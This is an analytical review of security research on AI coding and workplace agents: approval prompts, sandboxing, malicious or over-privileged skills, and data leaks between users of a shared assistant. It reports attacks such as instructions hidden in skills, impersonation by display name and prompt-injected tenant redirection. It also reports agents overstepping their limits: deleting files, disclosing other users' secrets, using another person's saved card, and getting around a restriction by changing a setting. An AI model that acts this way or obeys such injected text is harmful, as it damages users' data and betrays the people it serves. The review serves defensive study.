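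The survey also asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities for only 2%. People can choose the setting that suits them on a personal machine, but a shared assistant with one setting will prompt some users too often and others too rarely. Users who find the prompts tiresome have the stronger incentive to change the setting.

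### Reports of damaged and leaked files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents that damaged or leaked files, or could do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers classified the causes with help from an AI agent, whose work they checked.

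Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 reports. The user had let actions run automatically in 80 of them, and the approval prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups. One prompt showed only *python3 setup.py*, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code is in the file, so the user could not tell from the prompt what would happen.

Other reports describe why people loosened their protections. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clear duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In 77 reports, a restriction on the product's own file tools didn't apply to shell commands. An extension's permission list can have the same gap if the agent also has shell access.

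The 80 automatically approved cases make up 28% of the reports, but this doesn't show that automatic approval is especially dangerous. If about a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, as in Claude Code in mid-2026, one would expect those sessions to produce a similar share of the reports even if prompts made no difference. The reports are also not a fair sample of agent use, so they are better evidence of how damage happens than of how often it happens. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a leak, which they may never discover.

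### The cost of interruptions

People have good reasons to avoid prompts. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. In OpenAI's snapshot, automated review stopped the work to ask the user three times, compared with the 720 times manual approval would have stopped it.

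In one of Vorwerck's customer stories, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes waiting the next morning. In another, a manager at Garner Health, which gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, described the tedium of maintaining lists of approved commands by hand. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they are unlikely to include disappointed customers. The basic problem is real, though, and it also arises when an agent receives a ticket at three in the morning and no one may be available to approve its actions.

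Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. It doesn't say whom it compared them with. The difference may arise because productive developers are more likely to adopt auto mode, or because teams adopt it when they have work that suits long unattended runs. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work, since a developer can split the same change into several.

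The comparison of harm in flagged sessions has a less obvious problem. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The shares given earlier, 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, count unrequested harm of severity 7 or higher. Manual approval had the higher share at every severity level tested.

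Users chose their own mode, and the result also depends on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and 30 in each group contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 476 manual sessions and 1,250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged automated sessions would contain such harm, even though neither mode was safer. Automated sessions might well attract more flags if they run longer and contain more actions. Many actions in the manual sessions may also have run under broad allow rules, without anyone looking at them.

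Anthropic could get closer to a causal answer by comparing plans where auto mode became the default in August with plans where it became the default later. It could measure how output and harm changed in each group before the second group switched. Customers on different plans do different work, but this would at least avoid comparing people who chose auto mode with people who didn't.

### Fewer prompts through sandboxing

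A sandbox can reduce interruptions without requiring a person or a model to judge each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. OpenAI's snapshot is consistent with this, as 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

The 84% figure measures convenience, and how much the sandbox improves security depends on what it covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's machine. The same code would therefore be sandboxed as a skill's script but not as a local MCP server. To contain both, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

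Sandboxes can also create prompts. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work, for example because it blocked a project's tests or left important files exposed. When the sandbox blocks a command, some products offer to rerun it without the sandbox, and repeated offers push people to turn the sandbox off altogether. An extension that needs broad network access could push a whole team to do the same.

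### People who don't write software

Most of this evidence comes from programmers, but a growing number of non-programmers use agents too. By June 2026, knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex's more than five million weekly users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

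A broad rule has the same effects for every group of users because those effects depend on the software, but approval rates may differ between groups. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that developers can usually read a shell command, whereas an office worker shouldn't be expected to judge one that finds and deletes temporary files. Anthropic therefore ran Claude Cowork's code inside a virtual machine instead of relying on users' approval. It later moved local MCP servers outside the virtual machine, partly because some need to reach other programs on the computer. Administrators decide which of these servers to enable, and users who are less able to assess a server depend more on that decision.

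Office workers might write fewer allow rules by hand, since that takes some knowledge of commands, but they can choose "don't ask again" with one click. They may also judge requests well when the wording is plain, as Yan's earlier experiment with people outside the software industry suggests.

Mistakes could also do more harm to users who aren't developers. Developers normally keep their code under version control and can restore an earlier copy. Even so, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable in the damage reports where the outcome was known. A support team that keeps its customer records in an ordinary shared folder may have no earlier version to restore.

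## Measurements of published extensions

Most published skills seem well meant, but many could do serious damage if something went wrong. In one large sample from 2026, about half could run shell commands, and about one in twenty looked malicious or suspicious. A platform that grants access by default is therefore mostly granting it to well-meant skills, but these are still exposed to mistakes, prompt injections and hostile updates.

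### What skills can do

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two public marketplaces, ClawHub and SkillsMP, in July and August 2026. The study left out the most popular skills, which already attract scrutiny, and those that nobody used. A language model read every file in each skill and listed what the skill could do.

| Ability, judging by the skill's files | Share of skills |
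|---|---|
| Run shell commands | 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Use passwords, keys or other credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated ability | 70% |

An unrestricted shell usually brings everything else in the table with it.

The shares are rough, since the researchers report no error rate for these labels. A manual count gave a lower figure for credentials. When Pan and colleagues designed SkillGuard, two of them read 1,260 skills from SkillsMP and noted every resource that the text explicitly told the agent to use. They found that 45 skills (3.6%) mentioned secrets such as passwords or keys. This figure may be lower because the samples differ and because a model that reads a whole skill can infer access that the instructions never mention.

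Pandey and colleagues had an agent try nearly all of the skills in a sandbox and recorded shell use in only 518 (8%). One short session uses few of a skill's functions, so the result doesn't contradict the 50% figure. The test also can't show that the skills caused the shell use, because the agent used the shell in comparison runs without any skill.

A consent screen that warned about shell access would be accurate for half of all skills, so users would soon get used to it. A warning about a rarer combination of capabilities would be more informative. About 6% of the skills could both use credentials and send data out, and 10% combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, which together make a leak possible.

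Popular skills still need warnings. On SkillsMP, 36% of skills in the least-starred group had significant risks, compared with 43% in the most-starred group. On ClawHub, the share rose from 62% in the least-downloaded group to 70% in the most-downloaded. Popular skills probably do more, which gives them more ways to cause harm.

### Vulnerable, over-privileged and malicious skills

An extension can be vulnerable, over-privileged or malicious, and it can be any one of these without the others. The support engineer's ticket extension would be vulnerable if it didn't check the folder names that customers write, because somebody could exploit the mistake. It would be over-privileged if it read payroll files that it didn't need, and malicious if she wrote it to send her colleagues' passwords to herself. Published figures range from 0.16% to 26%, largely because researchers count different things.

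*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, which comes from a search for dangerous patterns of any kind. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest, which includes only skills the team confirmed to be malicious. The two teams share several members and used the same two marketplaces a month apart.

| Study | Skills | How it detected behaviour | Share flagged | Known errors |
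|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Text patterns, then a model | 26.1% with a dangerous pattern | 13% of flagged skills were fine; it missed 17.5% of vulnerable ones |
| Wu and colleagues (SkillScope) | 68,312 | Repeated runs with an action removed | 9.6% over-privileged | About 6% of flagged skills were fine |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | A model reading the files, then a sandbox run | 5.4% malicious or suspicious | False alarms not reported |
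| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Text patterns, a sandbox run, then two human reviewers | 0.16% malicious | Few false alarms; an unknown number missed |

Nearly half of the 26.1% had only minor problems, such as an unpinned dependency, where the skill installs whatever version of another package is current. Liu, Wang and colleagues rated 5.2% of all skills as high severity and described these as likely malicious. That label seems too strong, because a skill received it automatically if it matched certain patterns, including some that legitimate software also contains. When the researchers examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23.

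Pandey and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that their 5.4% is close to this 5.2%, though they call it weak evidence. I would give it almost no weight, given how the 5.2% arose. About a third of the skills with any sign of threat in their own sample were openly offered hacking tools, which a security tester might reasonably want. Reading the files and running the skill flagged 336 skills in total, but both methods flagged only 11 of them. Metano Labs, which employs three of the five authors, built the scanner, and nobody outside has evaluated it.

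The researchers read 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had cleared and found no missed threats, so the plausible miss rate among cleared skills is at most about 2.1%. At that rate, the 5,971 cleared skills would include about 125 missed threats, more than a third of the number flagged.

Liu, Chen and colleagues used a much stricter test. They first used text patterns to narrow 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate in a container that held fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did with them. Of the 762 that behaved suspiciously, two researchers independently confirmed 157 as malicious. The marketplaces later removed all 157. One actor had published more than half of them, so the total reflects that actor's persistence as much as how common malicious authors are.

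The resulting 0.16% is a minimum because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and skills that matched no pattern were never run. When the researchers reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would add about 78 to the total. Another 93% contained code that had not activated in that time. Such code is often harmless, but the test can't confirm that it was.

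If the twenty teammates chose ten skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 2% at the lower of these estimated rates. At Pandey and colleagues' rate, the chance of getting at least one malicious or suspicious skill would be 43%. The chance that at least one of the ten could run shell commands would be 99.9%. People don't choose skills at random, but the comparison suggests that a platform can be much surer of how much access it is granting than of whether any author will abuse it.

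A skill's description is little help in spotting malice. Nearly three-quarters of the 157 malicious skills did something their documentation gave no reason to expect. One, called *math-calculator*, opened a connection that let an outsider control the machine. Checking only the scripts would also have missed the 84% of harmful elements that were in the written instructions.

An approval prompt can also come too late to stop harmful code. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which used a harmless cover story to hide their purpose. One included instructions to download a "driver package" that ran harmful code during installation, before users had given the agent any command.

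### Testing whether an action was necessary

Because over-privilege depends on the user's request, SkillScope, the system by Wu and colleagues, tests for it by removing an action and running the task again:

1. It maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, including how one leads to another.
2. A model picks out actions that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
3. For each of these, SkillScope writes realistic user requests that would cause the agent to reach the action, along with any test files they need.
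4. It runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once with the original skill and once with the action removed or disabled.
5. A model judges whether the request authorised the action, and whether the second run still did what the user wanted. The action is over-privileged if it was unauthorised or unnecessary.

SkillScope found over-privilege in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. In 84% of these, at least some of the over-privilege came from the written instructions. The count includes skills whose unnecessary actions did no harm, so it doesn't measure how many skills are dangerous. It may also miss over-privilege that appears only when users make requests the system didn't cover.

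The detector's accuracy is better supported than most. On 200 hand-labelled skills, it found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the 100 others. A manual check of 300 skills flagged in the full sample found that about 94% were correct. The detector therefore probably makes fewer false alarms on ordinary skills than on the test set, since a 6% false-alarm rate on ordinary skills in the full sample would make more than half of its 6,590 flags wrong.

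Wu and colleagues then tried to fix 95 over-privileged skills. Deleting the actions that some requests didn't require left only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks working, because other requests did require them. SkillScope instead rewrote each skill so that those actions ran only when a request required them. All 249 tasks still worked, and cases of over-privilege fell from 472 to 54.

The new conditions work well against careless mistakes by skill authors, but they aren't a security barrier because they are partly written instructions that the model has to detect and follow. In some of the remaining cases, the model missed them among the skill's other text.

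### Approvals already written into public projects

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to check the configuration files of 2,660 agent setups and 511 skill collections on GitHub. Of the setups, 2.5% allowed any shell command or gave broad access to a program that can run others, such as Python. A further check found skills with similarly broad advance approvals in 3.8% of setups and 3.7% of collections.

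Those shares are far below Anthropic's usage figures, in which at least 24% of active command-line users had a very broad rule. The likely reason is that people keep such rules in unpublished personal settings, so public projects are a poor guide to the approvals in force.

Unpinned versions were more common. Of the 1,063 setups that configured MCP servers, 24.5% started at least one without specifying its version. This weakens consent even when the platform shows the user the exact startup command, because the command can stay the same while the code it downloads changes. Almost every skill in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on other packages also left at least one unpinned.

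Kapner and colleagues also found a mistake in their own scanner. It had treated permission to use *find*, a program that searches for files, as permission to run anything, because *find* can launch other programs. A separately written checker gave the same result, but Claude Code doesn't automatically approve that use of *find*, so the team withdrew 62 findings. Agreement between two detectors is weak evidence when the same people wrote both from the same assumption. The researchers also didn't measure how many broad approvals the scanner missed.

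### Why authors struggle to list the access a skill needs

A phone app's code largely determines which permissions it can use, but a skill's tool calls depend on the model. An instruction to "check why the disk is full" doesn't name a tool, and the agent might follow it by listing one folder or by searching the entire machine. In Pan and colleagues' hand count, 38% of skills had no explicit instruction to use a file, program, website or other protected resource, though an agent following them could still use several.

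Few skills currently appear to declare their tools accurately. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample listed any tools in the field used to approve them in advance. The list matched the skill's apparent abilities in 166 cases, or 2.7% of the full sample. Of the 770 lists, 59% left something out, 39% included something unnecessary, and some did both.

Authors aren't at fault for all the omissions. Tools listed in the field run without a prompt, so an author who wants users to approve each shell command is right to leave the shell out. Unnecessary entries are worse than omissions because they remove prompts for tools the skill doesn't need. A platform can't build an accurate consent screen from this field, partly because the field has no way to list credentials.

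A new kind of declaration could fix the vocabulary, but a fixed list would still be too broad for some requests or too narrow for others.

### How SkillGuard gives skills their own permissions

SkillGuard tries to make declarations enforceable. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it may need. Each entry names an ability, such as deleting files, and a rule: allow, ask the user, or deny. An entry can also set limits, for example that the skill may use only certain folders. SkillGuard then works as follows:

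1. When a session starts, it loads a baseline policy with the default permissions for that workspace.
2. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in the skill's manifest to a live session policy.
3. Before the agent uses a tool, SkillGuard works out which ability the call requires and checks it against the live policy, including any limits.
4. If the rule is to ask, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session, or refuse. Allowing it for the session keeps the original limits, so approving one folder doesn't open the others.
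5. If the call is a shell command, a model also reads the command and any scripts it refers to. It lists the abilities they would use, and SkillGuard checks each of those. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command.

The fifth step keeps shell access from bypassing the other entries, but it also makes enforcement depend partly on how a model interprets the command.

Pan and colleagues are inconsistent about how SkillGuard handles actions that need a permission the manifest leaves out. In one passage it asks the user, and in another it blocks the action. In their tests, which used 50 skills with three agents, it blocked such actions. They either blended an attacker's instruction into each skill's ordinary text or inserted it more obviously.

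| Agent | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 93% → 93% |
| Codex | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 98% → 78% |
| Claude Code | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 71% → 71% |
| All three | 35% → 21% | 37% → 18% | 87% → 81% |

Each cell gives the result without SkillGuard and then with it. Codex had the largest proportional fall in successful attacks but also lost a fifth of its legitimate tasks, which is a serious drawback for a team that relies on it. The Claude Code results are weak evidence for or against SkillGuard because so few attacks succeeded without it. All three agents ran small models, so the rates without SkillGuard may not apply to the strongest current models.

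The tests also favoured the manifests because the researchers wrote them from the safe version of each skill, without the attack. This reasonably models a trusted skill that somebody later tampers with. But an author who was malicious from the beginning could write a manifest that asked for network access and give a plausible reason for it.

The number of prompts SkillGuard would add is unknown, because the tests automatically approved every request declared in the manifest, so no person answered any prompts. The manifests averaged 7.4 permissions per skill. In the larger sample of real skills, about 53% of permissions were in the "dangerous" class, which SkillGuard always asks about, according to one description. These figures roughly suggest that users would be asked about four permissions per skill, and asked again whenever they chose "allow once".

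Pan and colleagues argue that the results understate SkillGuard's protection because a real user could refuse a suspicious request. This is true in principle, but the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

Some attacks got past SkillGuard because they used permissions the skill legitimately needed. In one, an email skill used its permission to send mail to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. In another, a document skill replaced politically sensitive words in a file the user had asked it to edit.

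### Manifests for MCP servers

MCP servers should be easier to describe, because a server's tools run code that somebody can inspect in advance. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) generated manifests automatically from the source code of popular servers. They sent 96 to the servers' developers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. The remaining fifth would either break something or grant too many permissions, so a developer still needs to check each manifest.

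AgentBound enforces the manifest on the server program itself, whereas SkillGuard checks the agent's tool calls. In the AgentBound paper's example, a Google Maps server's code secretly switches from Google's address to an attacker's. The agent's tool call still looks normal, but a limit on the server's network access can stop the connection. The checks added an average of 0.6 milliseconds.

Bühler and colleagues exclude misuse of granted permissions from AgentBound's scope, so an email server could still forward the inbox. AgentBound also can't control a skill's instructions, which may lead the agent to use other tools.

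### A manifest for the ticket extension

Suppose the support engineer writes a SkillGuard manifest for her ticket extension. It might contain these entries:

| Ability | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Allow | The log folder |
| Delete files | Allow | The log folder |
| Run shell commands | Ask | No commands on a banned list |
| Call the ticket system | Allow | No limit on the address |
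| Send other data to the web | Not declared | |

This would improve on the assistant's unrestricted shell. If a customer's ticket named the billing folder, SkillGuard should block the deletion because the folder is outside the limit, even if the model had been fooled. A consent screen based on the manifest could also show the engineer's colleagues the extension's specific permission to delete files in the log folder.

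But the manifest can't define "old". A customer who had broken into an account could write a ticket asking the assistant to delete that morning's logs, which might be the only record of the break-in. The logs are in the permitted folder, so the manifest would allow the deletion. A purpose-built tool that could delete only files at least 30 days old would prevent this without needing shell access.

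Ticket replies are another gap. A customer could ask the assistant to include the last hundred lines of a log in its answer, and those lines might contain another customer's data. The assistant is allowed both to read the log and to call the ticket system. The limits on web addresses that Pan and colleagues recommend wouldn't help here because the data would leave through the correct address.

Some legitimate tickets would also fail. If an old database backup had filled the disk, the extension would need to delete a file outside the log folder. The engineer could widen the manifest, but every later ticket would then have the wider access.

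As Pan and colleagues describe it, SkillGuard's live policy checks an action against the permissions of the whole session, which include those of every skill the agent has loaded. If the session included a colleague's newsletter skill with permission to send data to the web, an instruction in a ticket might be able to use that permission even though the ticket extension never declared it. The policy also records that a user granted a permission, but not which user. If all twenty teammates shared a session, one person's "allow this session" would apply to everybody.

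## Security tests of agents shared by several users

When one of the twenty teammates enables an extension, the other nineteen are protected only if the platform prevents the extension from accessing their files, logins and conversations. Security tests from 2026 suggest that popular agents do this badly. In the most systematic test, one user could obtain another user's data on all four agents tested.

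### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues published that test in May. They chose the most popular GitHub project in each of four categories. OpenClaw represented full-featured assistants. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation that runs some tools in a sandbox. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code to make it easier to review. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

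The researchers used the recommended default settings, arguing that most users would have these and can't be expected to know which stricter ones they need. For Nanobot, they turned on a sandbox that is off by default but recommended in its documentation. They ran each agent in a virtual machine that they reset to a clean copy before every test. They judged success by monitoring the operating system for events such as file writes and network traffic, rather than relying on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in up to three trials.

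Five of the sixteen attacks used a skill. The other eleven came from someone who could only send messages to the agent. The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each agent.

| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over injected commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
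| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

IronClaw's total of seven looks better than it is because four of the attacks didn't apply to it. Pirch and colleagues attribute its result partly to its having fewer features. The totals also give equal weight to stealing a password and listing someone's contacts, so they are a poor way to rank the agents. The tests show which attacks are possible, but not how often each would succeed.

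### Why a sandbox didn't separate the users

On all four agents, the isolation failures let one user retrieve a secret that another had given the agent. On every agent except Nanobot, a user could also alter another person's data and find out who else had been in contact with the agent. Where the skill attacks applied, a skill could read another skill's private file and overwrite the agent's memory.

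The sandboxing failures exposed the agent and its host machine. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, and attacks could make it overwrite its own code, change its configuration, and reveal its system prompt and saved credentials. The other three agents' sandboxes stopped most of these attacks, though IronClaw still let a user change its configuration and NemoClaw revealed its system prompt.

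NemoClaw blocked four of the five sandboxing attacks but none of the five isolation attacks. Its container surrounds the whole agent, which protects the host machine, but every user's data is inside the same container. A team that puts its shared assistant in a container may therefore protect the server but not teammates from one another. To isolate users, Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each one a separate session store and tool workspace. They found no deliberate isolation of this kind in any of the four agents.

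All four agents also sent unsolicited messages to a third person when a user told them to. This makes poor isolation more dangerous, because an attacker who reaches private data can also send it out.

### How much a better model helps

The main tests used Qwen3.5-122b, an open-weight model. Pirch and colleagues then repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models.

| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw | Successful attacks on IronClaw |
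|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122b | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 16 | 7 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 16 | 6 of 12 |

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That fits the results for IronClaw, but on OpenClaw the number of successful attacks fell sharply, from sixteen to five. Five is probably too low, because to save money the researchers did not rework the requests that failed on OpenClaw. The results therefore do not show that GPT-5.5 makes OpenClaw safer than IronClaw.

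Even with GPT-5.5, OpenClaw disclosed another user's secret. On IronClaw, the same model retrieved the secret but blacked out part of it before replying. IronClaw had still let the model read data that the requesting user had no right to see, so only the model's judgment protected the owner. Newer models may refuse more often, but requests to read a colleague's file are often legitimate on a shared assistant, and the model may have no way to tell which ones aren't.

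### One person's consent and everyone's data

Pirch and colleagues installed the test skills themselves and did not vary whether extensions were on by default or required opt-in. Their results show what an extension might reach once it is installed, but can't show which default would let in more harmful extensions.

On an ordinary shared deployment, an extension runs with the agent's rights, so it can also reach other users' files, saved logins and transcripts, and the agent's memory of those users. The operating system has no record of which user agreed to the extension. Where users share all of these, one user's consent gives the extension access to everyone's data, even if the settings screen labels the permission as personal.

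This is an inference, because none of the sixteen attacks involved one user enabling a skill that then stole another user's data. But an ordinary message was enough to get another user's secret, and a skill can give the same model the same instruction. A skill with a script may be able to take the data without the model following any such instruction.

Opt-in consent for extensions also can't prevent the eleven attacks that came from ordinary users. If a teammate can extract a colleague's data with the assistant's built-in tools, refusing every extension won't stop the teammate from doing so.

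### The trust OpenClaw assumes

By OpenClaw's standards, much of what Pirch and colleagues count as a successful attack is expected behaviour between people who trust one another. According to its documentation, an agent with tools and no sandbox can, by default, list, read, search and message every session on the gateway, including other users' sessions. A sandboxed session can't do this, but its transcript remains visible to agents outside the sandbox, so a user who works in a sandbox is still exposed to colleagues who don't.

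Operators can narrow these defaults so that an agent sees only its own sessions. They can also give teammates named roles with different rights, which OpenClaw describes as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation". Neither measure would help much if the agent could read the transcript files through an unrestricted shell. By default, OpenClaw lets agents run shell commands on the host without an approval prompt, because it assumes a single trusted operator.

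OpenClaw's policy on vulnerability reports follows from the same assumption. It takes no action on reports that:

- assume hostile users on one shared gateway
- treat a session label as if it were a login
- object only to the default visibility of sessions
- describe a prompt injection that doesn't bypass a policy, login or sandbox

A report that one teammate can read another's transcript would probably fall into one of these groups, so the number of advisories OpenClaw publishes is a poor measure of how well it separates users.

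The disagreement is mostly about who should be responsible for security. Pirch and colleagues think a system should be secure without expert configuration, while OpenClaw expects the operator to keep people who don't trust one another on separate gateways. That is reasonable for an assistant that one person runs at home, but harder to defend for one in a company chat, where most of the people affected will never read the documentation.

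An apparently earlier version of OpenClaw's guidance described a single-user personal assistant. The version that covers teams whose members trust each other also lists group chats as a supported use. The twenty teammates would qualify as such a team, but the customers who write their tickets would not be part of it. OpenClaw warns operators to assume that the model can be manipulated, and attributes most failures to cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

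### Two weeks with live agents

Pirch and colleagues ran scripted attacks. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead invited twenty AI researchers to interact with and try to break six live OpenClaw agents over two weeks in February. Four of the agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own virtual machine and an email account, and people other than the owner could message it on Discord.

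The agents carried out most requests from these other people, including shell commands that did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when asked for the whole email that contained it.

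The agents sometimes identified people by their display names. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's in a channel where the agent had already dealt with him, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was different and refused. In a new private channel, it accepted the same false name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the impostor administrative access. A platform that collects consent for extensions through chat would have the same problem unless its code, not the model, checked who was answering.

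Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, so their eleven case studies can't show how common these failures are. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against giving untrusted people access, and gave the agents unrestricted shells, in some cases with full administrator rights. The study is best read as a test of what happens when a team sets up a shared assistant without following the guidance. None of the failures described here required an extension.

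### Harm without an attacker

Sharing can also cause problems when no user is malicious. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested this by giving agents tasks for one user at a time, with a memory containing 763 logins from 99 simulated users. In the main setup, the memory search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required. The agents seldom used these logins. One model used them in none of 60 runs, but did so in three runs when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

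The result changed when the user's own login was missing and the memory presented one other person's login as the user's. Each of the seven models then used that login in at least 28 of 35 runs, and changed something in the other person's account in 4 to 15 runs. In one case, a user asked for earbuds, the agent bought them with another person's saved card, and the benchmark marked the task as a complete success.

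The researchers designed this situation to be risky, so its rates don't apply to ordinary use. But a similar problem could plausibly arise with the team's assistant. Suppose the company never gave a teammate access to the customer database, but the assistant remembers the support engineer's login. If she asks for a customer's record, the assistant might use that login and give her access the company meant to refuse.

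Labelling each login with its owner's name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 matched runs to one. Much of the misuse returned when the label was wrong, so the name has to come from a verified account. Labels also leave the passwords in the prompt, where an extension or a prompt injection could get at them. In So and colleagues' tests, only splitting the memory by user kept other people's logins out of the prompt entirely. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes another experiment in which either splitting the store or filtering entries by owner could block disclosure between users.

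Hosted assistants often keep each user's memory separate. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie memory to the user's account. This wouldn't separate the twenty teammates' memories if the assistant in their chat system used a single account for all of them.

Shared memory can also spread one person's harmless preference to other users. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent saves this, then gives a wrong answer to a colleague who means the calendar year. In tests with GPT-4o, saved conventions changed the results of 57–71% of later users' runs. The researchers wrote the conventions to cause errors and paired them with related tasks, so the figures show how easily a convention can spread, but they don't measure how often teams have this problem.

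In the ticket extension, "old" is an obvious example of such a word. If the engineer tells the assistant that "old" logs on a test machine are those from before today, the assistant might later apply the same definition to a colleague's live server. Rewriting conversations before saving them reduced the problem from 57% to 6% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one set of medical records, where the agent also saved program code.

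*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested shared agent systems on 265 workplace scenarios, all solvable without revealing anything improper. Giving each user a separate agent and separate data substantially reduced leaks, largely because the agents shared less information overall, but they also completed the tasks less well. Even the best models did not reliably keep information from people who shouldn't see it. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a likely reason is that developers train most models to talk with one person and not to track who may know what.

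### Logins that cover several tenants

Even if a remote MCP server separates its tenants properly, a login that covers too many of them can undermine that separation. Many such servers let the caller name a tenant, then check that the caller's login is entitled to that tenant's data. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the caller is an agent, the model chooses the tenant, and text from an outsider can influence its choice. If the login covers five tenants, a prompt injection can redirect the request to any of the five and the check will pass, which makes this a case of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

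In an experiment by Baig and colleagues, a server with a correct check granted all 26 requests that agents made for a tenant outside the current task. The researchers then removed the tenant's name from the tool so that agents couldn't request a different one. Agents still got around this in 12 of 56 trials by changing a setting that determined whose data they could see. The researchers therefore recommend deriving the tenant from a cryptographically signed login that the agent can't edit.

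The data a remote server can reach therefore depends on the login it receives, even when each member consents separately. If the twenty teammates connect through one company-wide login, an individual opt-in limits who sees the tool but not whose data it can return.

### Five designs for the ticket extension

The table shows who could be harmed under five designs if the ticket extension is malicious or an attacker takes control of it through a ticket. In the first four, the team uses one gateway with one operating-system account, one memory, one set of saved logins and no sandbox. In the fifth, each member counts as a tenant. No study has compared these designs directly, so the entries are inferences from the tests above and from how the platforms work.

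| Design | Files | Stored credentials | Agent memory | Outgoing messages | Convenience lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On for everyone | All 20 | All 20 | All 20 | Anyone the assistant can contact | None at first |
| One member's opt-in enables it for everyone | All 20, after one yes | All 20, after one yes | All 20, after one yes | Anyone the assistant can contact, after one yes | Somebody has to enable it |
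| Opt-in for that member only | All 20, after one yes | All 20, after one yes | All 20, after one yes | Anyone the assistant can contact, after one yes | Each user has to enable it |
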